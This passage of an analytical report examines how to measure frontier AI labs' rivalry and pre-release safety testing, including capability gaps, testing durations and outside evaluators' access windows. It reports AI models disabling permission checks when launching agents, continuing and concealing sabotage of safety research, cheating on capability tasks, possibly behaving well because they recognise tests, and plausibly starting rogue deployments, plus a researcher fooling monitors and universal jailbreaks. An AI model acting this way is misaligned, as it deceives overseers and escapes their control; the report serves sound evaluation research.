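| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.0 | No | Parity | Parity |
| Jun–Aug 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.8 | Parity | Parity | No |

The tests give the same result for 11 of the 20 months. For February, October and November 2025, and every month from March to August 2026, the result depends on the definition used. The results differ most in April 2026, when OpenAI had its largest lead in over a year but kept it for only 47 days. That summer, Fable 5 led by less than a point and was still ahead after 84 days.

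The threshold matters as much as the type of test. At a rate of 15 points a year, six of the 20 months count as parity with a threshold of one month, 12 with two months and 17 with three. Lowering the rate to 14 points a year reduces the two-month threshold from 2.5 points to 2.3, so April and May 2025 no longer count as parity.

The tenure test is seriously flawed as a way to study release decisions because it depends on how long a lab's lead lasts, which the lab cannot know while preparing a launch. A rival's hasty launch also shortens that lead, so the test partly measures the haste it is supposed to help explain.

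The gap test should use the gap just before each release, because the release itself changes the gap. OpenAI led xAI by 0.6 points the day before GPT-5 came out and by 3.1 points the day after. OpenAI had made its decisions about testing GPT-5 under the smaller lead.

Other labs can trail the frontier even when the top labs are about level. At the end of August 2026, Google was 5.4 points behind Fable 5, xAI was 6.3 behind and Meta was 7.3 behind. At a rate of 14 points a year, those gaps equal 4.6 to 6.3 months of progress. A study of Meta's caution needs to use Meta's own gap to the frontier, and perhaps also its gap to xAI, which was only one point ahead of it. The gap can also depend on which rivals are counted. In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek was closer to OpenAI than Google was, and including it would cut that month's gap from 6.5 points to about 3.

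### How revisions change the answer

Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, so old scores change, and small revisions can reverse the order of close rivals. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. In the mid-2026 scores used in Epoch AI's tenure study, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 161.3 to 161.0. By September, Fable 5 led again. On the mid-2026 scores, GPT-5.5 Pro would have kept its lead past 60 days, and April and May 2026 would fail the tenure test.

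The intervals changed even more. In the mid-2026 data, GPT-5's ran from 147.3 to 156.3 and Grok 4's from 144.7 to 153.7, so they overlapped widely. In the September edition, Grok 4's interval ends below GPT-5's fixed score, although the gap between the two models is almost the same. The mid-2026 intervals probably include uncertainty about the whole scale, which shifts both models' scores together without changing the gap between them. With those intervals, all five months that fail the overlap test in the table would pass it. The test would then count nearly every month as parity, so it could not help explain differences in caution.

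Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change of method from November 4, 2026. The new method uses a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each score and allows direct comparisons between models. The probability that one model is better than another would be more useful than a check of whether their ranges overlap. Scores from before the change should not be compared with scores from after it. The safest procedure is to take every score from one dated edition, then repeat the analysis with another edition.

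### What the public scores leave out

A single scale can underrate a lab's strengths. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may get low scores, and it publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A lab could trail by three points overall and still lead in software engineering. If most of its revenue comes from programmers, the software engineering index may be a better measure of its competitive position.

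The gap also depends on which products are included. OpenAI's lead in spring 2026 came largely from Pro versions, which cost more to use than its standard models. Without them, its end-of-March lead falls from 3.6 points to 1.5, and its end-of-May lead from 4.0 to 0.9. Both months then count as parity under the gap test. The data behind Epoch AI's tenure study also lack ECI values for two of the strongest rival products, xAI's Grok 4 Heavy and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, both from summer 2025.

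Labs also have models that the public cannot use yet, and OpenAI's o3 was an unusually visible example. In the same data, its publication date is December 20, 2024 and its release date is April 16, 2025. In the table, OpenAI is 0.9 points ahead of Anthropic at the end of February 2025, but o3 eventually scored 5.3 points more than Anthropic's best model from February. The December version of o3 may have been weaker than the one OpenAI released. Even so, OpenAI had good reason to think its lead was larger than its public models suggested.

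### The closeness that labs perceive

A lab decides how long to test a model based on what it believes about its rivals at the time, and it has to guess what they will launch next. If it fears a launch that never comes, it may hurry during a month when the public gap is wide. A surprise launch could narrow the gap by the end of the month, even though the lab made its decisions while feeling safe.

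Later revisions complicate the measurement further because they can change which lab leads. In an Epoch AI edition whose newest model dates from December 17, 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. In the September 2026 edition, GPT-5.2 leads by 153.3 to 153.1. The newer scores draw on more evidence, so they probably reflect the models' capabilities better, but the older ones are closer to what people at the two labs could have read at the time. A study of perceived closeness therefore needs the edition that was current at each release, while a study of measured closeness needs one edition throughout.

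Labs may not rely on the public index. According to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic used its own version, combining internal and external benchmarks, in its safety evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders who cannot see such figures have to infer how close a lab thinks its rivals are from executives' statements, leaked or court-released documents, and sudden changes to launch dates. This evidence is patchy, and executives have reasons to exaggerate both their lead and the threat from competitors. The evidence can still show whether a lab felt pressed in a month when the index suggests a comfortable lead.

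### Revenue, users and release frequency

Two labs can have equally capable models without competing for the same customers. Revenue shows more directly what a lab stands to lose. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At those rates, Anthropic could close a tenfold gap in a little over two years. OpenAI might feel more pressure from that trend than from a two-point change in ECI. But companies report revenue irregularly, and Todd's comparison leaves out Gemini because Google's AI income is hard to separate from its other income.

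Spending on computing power gives an earlier signal, because labs buy chips before they can sell the models that run on them. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. But spending is an awkward measure of closeness because chip supply also affects launch dates directly.

User numbers favor labs with a popular free chatbot and are a poor measure of those that sell mainly to businesses. Labs also count users differently, some by the week and others by the month. The most informative figure would be how many customers switch from one lab to another after a launch, but labs rarely publish it.

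Release frequency is easy to observe. The September edition lists new Anthropic models on three dates between January and August 2025 and on seven in the same months of 2026. OpenAI's count fell from seven to six. Launches also cluster. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day in February 2026, and xAI, OpenAI and Meta all released models within two days in July. Labs may be timing launches in response to one another, although with this many releases some would coincide by chance.

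However, release frequency has the same flaw as tenure when used to measure closeness. A lab that tests each model for less time can release models more often, so frequent releases may result from lower caution. A study that used release frequency to measure competition could therefore find a link between competition and short testing even if rivals had no influence on how long labs test. Revenue and the capability gap before launch are safer measures. Release frequency is better used to test Gan's prediction that labs develop models faster when more of them compete.

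## How long labs test their own models before release

In race models, precautions slow a lab down, and the days a lab spends safety-testing its own model fit that description closely. Labs seldom announce when they decided to launch, so outsiders usually have to count those days up to the release date.

Testing time can be measured from the end of training, from the first safety test, or from the completion of the final checkpoint, which is the version customers get. Counting from the end of training includes delays unrelated to safety. Counting from the first safety test covers the whole testing program, but much of that work may have gone into versions the public never sees. The time from final checkpoint to release is how long the lab could test the version it released, but it doesn't account for what the lab learned from earlier versions.

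There is also a case for measuring testing time up to internal use rather than public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends that labs test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, because a powerful model can endanger the public while only employees have it. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* likewise argues that delaying public release is not enough unless the lab also delays development and internal use. If employees use a model for two months while safety tests continue, measuring up to release counts those months as caution.

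### GPT-4 on different clocks

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* has enough dates to show how much the choice of clock matters.

| Clock | Starting point | Time to release |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | August 2022, day not given | 195 to 225 days |
| First safety test | Undated tests of earlier checkpoints | More than six months |
| OpenAI's own total | Not given | Six months |
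| Final checkpoint | March 10, 2023, at the latest | At least 4 days |

The four days come from an internal adversarial test, in which staff tried to make the launch version misbehave. That figure understates the total testing, because OpenAI had already tested several similar versions. The six months probably overstate it, because the card says that time went to safety research, risk assessment and iteration. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, describes six months of "iteratively aligning" the model, which includes retraining it as well as testing it. The website LifeArchitect, on its page *GPT-4*, quotes a version of OpenAI's paper that gives eight months for the same work.

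Measuring the testing period only up to the start of internal use would give yet another length. OpenAI's employees were already using GPT-4 for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming by launch day, but OpenAI did not say in the announcement when they started.

### The Financial Times investigation

On April 11, 2025, five days before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had sharply cut its safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups recently had "just days" to evaluate the latest models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had up to six months for GPT-4, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

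The sources also described less demanding tests. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning its models (training them further) to find out how dangerous they could become in areas such as biological weapons. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports the newspaper's finding that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. For example, the safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. A former technical employee also criticized OpenAI for testing checkpoints that it then continued to develop.

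The Decoder reports that, according to the sources, OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Investing.com's summary also mentions new Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek. But Windows Central quotes a person familiar with o3's testing who said the company wanted to release the technology faster because demand for it had grown. When demand is strong, a lab loses revenue with every week of delay, even if it has no close rival.

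Accounts from eight people are stronger evidence than a complaint from one disgruntled employee, and testers know how much time they had. They are less reliable on why they had that much time, because executives set the launch dates. People who are satisfied with their employer's testing also have little reason to contact a reporter. The investigation covers only one company, so it cannot show whether labs with more distant rivals tested for longer. It is consistent with an earlier Sun Journal article, which reported that OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party before testing of GPT-4o began in 2024.

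The contrast between six months and a few days is also less clear than it looks. GPT-4's six months cover research, testing and retraining on several versions of the model. OpenAI announced o3 nearly four months before releasing it, so it had some version of the model all that time. The "days" therefore probably describe how long particular testers had, or how long they had with a late version. If testing time is counted from the final checkpoint, the only certain figure for GPT-4 is also a matter of days. The sources' more important claim, that testing had become less thorough, does not depend on this comparison.

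OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard requires steps such as fine-tuning.

Whether the checkpoint argument holds depends on how much a model changes after the tests. GPT-4 changed in ways that mattered after the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that the released version had improved in some areas that had limited the early ones, including problem-solving. The later *GPT-4.5 System Card* warns only that results for the version in use may differ slightly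 from the published ones.

### What labs disclose about their testing dates

OpenAI appears to have published no total testing time comparable to GPT-4's six months for any 2025 or 2026 model. It has confirmed some of the practices behind the dispute, writing that it gives outside testers early checkpoints, some with fewer safeguards. It also reported restricting internal use of GPT-6 Astra, but that precaution does not show how long OpenAI tested the model.

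More is known about Anthropic, partly through outsiders. Claude Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. METR has charted Anthropic's internal models by the date when most employees could use them. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used that chart to compare internal and public models from late February to late September 2026. The internal models averaged about five points higher on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

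METR's dates are useful because they mark when broad internal use began, and METR wants dangerous-capability tests finished by then. But without the date of the first test, they don't show how long Anthropic tested. The five-point gap doesn't show this either.

Anthropic's autumn releases add little evidence because neither seems to have come with a start date for its safety tests. The dates in the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 set only the rough upper limit of three months described earlier. The next versions followed on November 9. Anthropic writes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that during "prerelease testing" the models helped engineers with software migrations and designed electronic devices. This tested what the product can do, and a lab that counted it would report more days of testing without doing any more safety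 work.

Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta do not appear to have disclosed when internal safety tests of their recent models began or how long they lasted. Outsiders therefore cannot compare testing times across the five labs, or even track them at a single lab from release to release. The labs must have the dates, because they schedule the tests.

### Why fewer days need not mean less testing

A script can send a model thousands of prompts overnight and have another model grade the replies. OpenAI already did some of this for GPT-4, with automated tests built to compare checkpoints during training. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 found slightly more misaligned behavior than in Claude Opus 5, but less than in Mythos 5. Once a lab has such an audit, running it on another model takes little new work.

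Labs can also run tests side by side. Five six-day tests take 30 days in sequence but six days in parallel, for the same amount of work. If a model is a small update, a lab can reuse its last assessment and examine only what has changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the newest card's update on alignment risk as a "delta," meaning the differences from an earlier assessment. Studies of testing time should therefore not treat a flagship model and a minor update as equivalent releases.

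How much time automation saves is uncertain. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now produce more than three days of research output for each day of human work. If safety testing had sped up threefold, six months of it would take two months, still far more than a few days. OpenAI also published that figure 17 months after the Financial Times investigation, when its agents were much better than in early 2025. Nor does automation address the complaint that OpenAI had skipped a test by not fine-tuning its newer models to look for dangerous abilities.

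The main reply to the automation argument is that some problems take time to find. Windows Central recounts that, according to one of the newspaper's sources, testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. If testing had lasted only a week, OpenAI would have released the model before anyone knew about those capabilities.

This is one person's recollection, and it does not settle whether a later model also needs two months of testing. Once testers have found a dangerous ability, they can write an automated test for it and run it on the next model on the first day. For GPT-4, OpenAI used its outside experts' findings to decide which automated tests to build. Automated tests therefore work best for known dangers. A new kind of danger may need the same slow search as before, and it is most likely to appear in the models that are furthest ahead of their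 predecessors.

Rare failures take many trials to find. Anthropic found one by monitoring its employees' ordinary use of Mythos 5.1. In fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored completions, the model started other agents with permission checks switched off. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 independent trials have about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, and 30,000 have a 95 percent chance. A lab with enough computing power could run 30,000 short trials in a day, but they would help only if they resembled the real work in which the failure occurs.

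Tests of long tasks are harder to shorten. If an agent goes wrong only on the fifth day of a project, no number of one-hour tests will show it, and testers need another five days to check a fix. OpenAI has written that tests designed for shorter-running models may miss unwanted actions by models that work on their own for a long time, and that no fixed set of evaluations can predict every behavior. As models take on longer projects, the shortest adequate test period may therefore grow, even while automation makes each test cheaper.

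### A fixed minimum before internal use

A rule proposed in November 2026 would make testing time much easier to measure. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a lab file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor. A hash is a short code computed from the model's weights, and it changes if the weights change. For a set number of calendar days after the filing, employees could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The minimum would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because problems with memory, long tasks or large groups of agents take longer to find.

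If a lab filed a checkpoint on June 1 under a 10-day rule, employees could start using it on June 11. If the lab trained it further and filed the new version on June 8, that version would have to wait until June 18. The lab could no longer test one version and then use a noticeably different one, and the auditor would know the date each wait began.

The lab could continue training during the wait, because annawang argues that blocking training too would encourage labs to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. The rule would cover only model families substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait, which leaves room for dispute about what counts as substantial. In an emergency, an auditor could release a checkpoint early.

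A legal minimum wait would make it harder to study how competition affects labs' care, because labs that all waited exactly 10 days could still differ in how careful they were. Researchers would have to look at any days labs added voluntarily and at the tests they ran.

Anthropic adopted a narrower version of the idea on November 30. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommends 60 to 90 days. He said that the company might lengthen its wait and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to build the next. The gap between his recommendation and Anthropic's commitment fits Gan's model, in which labs accept more delay under a common rule than alone. Amodei (2026), in *We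 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accordingly proposes such speed limits as a principle for legislation.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of waiting periods. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were this short because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. This weakens the case for using waiting periods to slow AI progress, but it also suggests that a lab could spend two weeks or two months testing while losing fairly little speed.

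## How much time and access outside testers get

Labs disclose little about how long they test their own models, but outside evaluators often publish the dates of their work. This makes the time evaluators get with a model easier to track across releases than internal testing time. Readers can also check what the labs report against the evaluators' accounts.

### Published access windows

Most figures in the table come from miclchen, who quotes the labs' system cards and METR's reports. A copy of METR's GPT-4.5 page on Longterm Wiki also dates the start of access to a week before release. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, gives the same starting date as miclchen for UK AISI's access to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute also asked labs for the longest continuous access that any outside tester had before a release, and the rows for Google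 DeepMind and xAI show their answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming organizations, which attack a model to find its weak points, had access from June 3. According to R&D World, OpenAI opened a preview to selected partners on June 26. By the time OpenAI published the card on July 9, the models were broadly available. SecureBio, which tested GPT-5.5, is a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. The last column gives each window in weekdays, ignoring public holidays.

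| Model | Release | Tester | Window | What the window measures | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months | First access to release, inferred | About 50 |
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | METR | 12 days | First access to end of testing | 9 |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | METR | 6 days | First access to end of testing | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Most of the work | 5 |
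| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days | Length of access | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | Apr 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Length of the work | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Unnamed | Over 3 weeks, at most 5 | Longest continuous access | Over 15, at most 25 |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | Unnamed | Over 5 weeks | Longest continuous access | Over 25 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | METR | 4 weeks | First access to release | 20 |
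| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | First access to release | 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Length of the work | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Length of testing | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | Length of testing | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Length of testing | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | Length of testing | 5 |
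| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | First to last day of testing | 6 |
| GPT-5.6, to preview | Jun 2026 | Four red-teaming groups | 23 days | First access to preview | 17 |
| GPT-5.6, to general release | Jul 2026 | Four red-teaming groups | 36 days | First access to general release | 26 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Sep 2026 | UK AISI | No access | None | 0 |

Excluding Mythos 5.1, the table has 13 windows in which a named evaluator tested an OpenAI or Anthropic model, with a median length of five weekdays. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from five weekdays for GPT-4.5 to 15 for o3 and 20 for GPT-5, then fell to 10 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI had five, six and three weekdays with successive Anthropic models. These are too few releases to establish a trend at either lab.

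METR says it had three weeks with o3, which suggests that the "just days" in the Financial Times report applied only to some testers or to a late checkpoint. OpenAI's system card lists 15 days for the same work, which matches METR's figure if OpenAI counted working days.

These windows are not all measured the same way, and the choice of end date changes their length. METR's six days with o1-preview run to the end of its testing on September 9, 2024. Measured to OpenAI's release of the model three days later, the window would be nine days. UK AISI tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days, and Anthropic launched the model 11 days after testing began. Measuring every window from first access to release would use the dates that are easiest to find, but it would credit labs with days after the evaluator had finished or lost access.

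### The 20-business-day standard

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets a minimum of 20 business days for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, describes the same period as often necessary for "substantially novel systems," so a week might be enough for a small update. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the EU code lets a lab go without outside evaluators if its model is demonstrably as safe as an existing one, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

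Only one of the 13 windows, GPT-5's, meets the standard, and it barely does. METR first got access exactly 20 weekdays before the release, but it is unclear whether METR could use the model for that whole time. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its longest continuous outside access lasted more than two weeks but no more than three, which is at most 15 business days. If that answer covers METR's work on GPT-5, none of the 13 windows meets the standard.

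Whether GPT-5.6 meets the minimum depends on which release date is used. The red-teaming groups had 17 weekdays before selected partners received the model and 26 before general release. The preview date is the better endpoint for studying risks from those partners' use, and the general release date is better for risks from the public's use. Mixing the two would make a lab that uses previews look as if it gave testers more time.

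The labs' survey answers are harder to assess. xAI reported giving testers more than five weeks, which would exceed the standard, but Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no frontier company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days. xAI did not name its testers, so outsiders cannot check its answer with them. Google DeepMind did not name its testers either, and UK AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. Meta's entry on outside testing of Llama 4 reads "not mentioned."

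Charnock and colleagues also write that evaluators with one to three weeks can run public benchmarks, try known attacks and find obvious weaknesses. They usually need more time to design new tests, adapt old ones to the model, build the software a test needs or repeat a failed run. These tasks matter most when a model has abilities its predecessors lacked, because existing tests may not cover them.

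### When Apollo Research gave no assessment

Apollo Research, which decided that its existing tests were not enough for Claude Opus 4.6, had at most eight weekdays to test the model before its release. It received a first checkpoint on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and a second on January 26. Anthropic launched the model on February 5. Apollo's actual testing time was shorter than the gap between those dates, according to miclchen.

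Apollo concluded that it would need to develop further experiments, expected this to take significant time, and decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic reported the decision in the system card and released the model.

Apollo had already raised a related concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. The model rarely deceived anyone in the tests, but it might have behaved well because it recognized them as tests. If a model can recognize tests, running the same ones for longer will not show how it behaves outside them. Evaluators need time to build scenarios that the model takes for real work.

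UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6 and completed its tests. Apollo appears to have had longer but declined to give a formal assessment. A record of outside testing should therefore include what each evaluator delivered as well as how many days it had. A refusal is also informative because it shows that experts judged, before launch, that they had too little time to answer the question. But evaluators depend on labs for future access, so they may be reluctant to refuse publicly. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing Apollo's refusal, because a lab that left one out of its system card would look more careful.

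### Why the number of days misleads

Charnock and colleagues divide model access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read replies, and sometimes the model's reasoning. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, or train it further on their own data. With white-box access, the evaluator can see and change all of the model's internal states. Labs can also give evaluators information about the training data, the product's setup, their own test results and their safeguards.

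Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels:

| Level | Model access | Examples of information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions and the chain of thought | The product's standing instructions to the model; statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
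| AL2 | Grey-box | Detailed descriptions of the lab's test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or launches that depend on the results |

Even the lowest level calls for 20 business days. Most releases in the table of testing windows gave outside testers less time than that, however deep their access was.

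Deeper access can partly make up for short testing time. Suppose evaluators want to know how often a model picks the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question, and the true rate is 30 percent. With black-box access, they need about 900 replies to estimate the rate to within three percentage points. If they can see the probability of each answer, one query gives them the rate. This helps less with a model that reasons at length before answering, because its answer depends on the reasoning it happened to produce.

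Safeguards are another reason the depth of testers' access can matter more than its length. An afternoon with a helpful-only version may reveal more about whether a model knows how to make a weapon than a month of refusals from the public version. Google DeepMind said in the survey that it allowed over three weeks of access, but its evaluators had at most the ordinary model with the safety filters switched off. OpenAI said it allowed three weeks at most but also provided a helpful-only version. OpenAI's shorter access was probably more useful for measuring dangerous knowledge.

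UK AISI's testing of GPT-5.6 provides more direct evidence. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that get past a model's safeguards on many different forbidden requests. OpenAI gave it the exact wording of the safety policies, the reasoning of the model that enforces them, and live feedback on which messages the filters had flagged. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Attackers would not have had this feedback and might have needed much longer, so hours of testing with this access may reveal as much as weeks of ordinary use.

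Access to a model's reasoning can also change what evaluators find. In another test, UK AISI put GPT-5.6 Sol in situations where someone had already begun to sabotage AI safety research. The model actively continued the sabotage in about 1 percent of runs. In 76 percent of those cases, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but did not disclose it to the user. Evaluators who saw only its messages to the user would have found the sabotage much harder to recognize. UK AISI did not have the full reasoning of the older models it used for comparison.

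But deeper access and more time cannot fully replace each other. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators need longer to use additional kinds of access, and that detailed documents are of little use to a team with no time to read them. And some hidden behaviors, such as a backdoor that a secret phrase activates, are very hard to find from a model's replies alone, however many weeks an evaluator has.

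METR had deep access to GPT-5.6 Sol but still could not measure its capabilities reliably. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

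METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but its own tests could not establish this, so it relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. With more days, METR might have been able to build tasks that were harder to cheat on, but the length of the testing period doesn't show how much that would have helped.

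How much testing gets done also depends on staffing. Charnock and colleagues assume that the number of evaluators stays constant, so a longer window means more hours of expert work. In practice, team sizes vary widely. Microsoft's red team used more than 70 experts on GPT-5 over several weeks, although Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and so not an independent tester. A small nonprofit could do far less in the same time.

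A better dataset would have one row for each evaluator on each release. It would list the dates of access, the checkpoint tested, the deepest level of model access, the documents supplied, the number of testers and whether the evaluator reached a conclusion. Researchers could then compare testing periods with similar levels of access.

### METR's periodic assessments

In 2026, METR began assessing companies as well as individual releases. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and shared non-public information, including how their employees used the models. METR examined whether the companies' AI agents could start a "rogue deployment," in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission.

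METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

The report draws on far more evidence than an evaluator can collect in a week before a launch. METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and incidents that the companies had reported privately. One of its researchers also worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. However, monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attack.

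METR considers periodic assessments much more promising for judging misalignment risk than assessments of a single model at its public release. In its report on GPT-5.6, METR warned that future models might behave better in tests only because they had learned to evade monitoring. To rule this out, evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems, which traditional pre-release evaluations do not provide.

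The Frontier Risk Report, however, interrupts the record of access windows, because an assessment of a company has no release date and therefore no window. If METR moved staff from pre-release tests to periodic assessments, the record would show shorter windows or none at all, even though the labs were being more open than before. The record would also understate Meta's openness, since Meta has no published window in the table but gave METR access to its most capable internal model. xAI would look better on windows alone, since it reported more than five weeks for Grok 4, but it was not among the four companies in METR's report.

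Document reviews cause a similar problem when they come after launch. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for the review, and METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. UK AISI had tested the model for three working days. METR's review was serious outside scrutiny, but it came three months after the launch, so it does not lengthen the access window.

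Periodic assessments may also be less affected by competition. A lab that hears of a rival's launch can cut a pre-release test from three weeks to one, but a periodic assessment follows its own schedule rather than a launch date. The lab could still refuse to take part or share less with the assessors. Participation and depth of access should therefore form a separate indicator, with its own dates, rather than count as extra days of pre-release testing.

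### The American request on UK AISI

The other break came from a US government request that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Politico reported the request on September 24, 2026, and traced it to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

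Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, releasing it at the start of that month only to a set of American organizations. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it was the first Anthropic model that UK AISI did not get to evaluate before release. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to these models as well.

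The administration soon reversed the restriction, so American developers could again give UK AISI early access, according to an October 11 Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The zero for Mythos 5.1 in the table therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had become less careful. A close rival might have given Anthropic a reason to skip the British tests, but the government's request would have led to the same zero even without a rival. The zero also doesn't mean that no government tested the model, since the request was meant to let American agencies test it first.

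The policy's start date is also unclear. The official said it applied to every new frontier model, yet UK AISI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release that summer. Either the American tests of that model came first or the policy was newer than the official suggested. A researcher therefore cannot drop only the releases between September 24 and October 11, because Mythos 5.1 and the three models of September 22 came out earlier and may also have been affected. It would be safer to treat UK AISI's windows as missing for all American models from the start of September until the reversal, and to check whether the results change if August is left out too.

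Meanwhile, US policy was expanding the government's access to models. In May 2026, the government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in renegotiated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that an executive order in June called for a voluntary process in which labs would share models with the government 30 days before broader release. A lab that followed the process would give the government 20 to 22 weekdays, about the same as the European standard.

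If CAISI's testing windows grew from one week to four under such a process, the average across all evaluators would rise even if labs gave everyone else less time. Each evaluator therefore needs its own data series, with the policy changes marked. From 2026 on, the access given to METR and other private evaluators may reflect labs' own choices more clearly, because neither the request nor the June process was about that access.

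## When safety documents appear and what they contain

The documentation lag is the time between a model's first public availability and the publication of its system card. It is one of the easiest indicators to collect. It measures openness directly but testing only indirectly, because a lab that publishes a card late may have launched before finishing its tests, or may have finished them and been slow to write them up.

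### Starting the clock and counting missing cards

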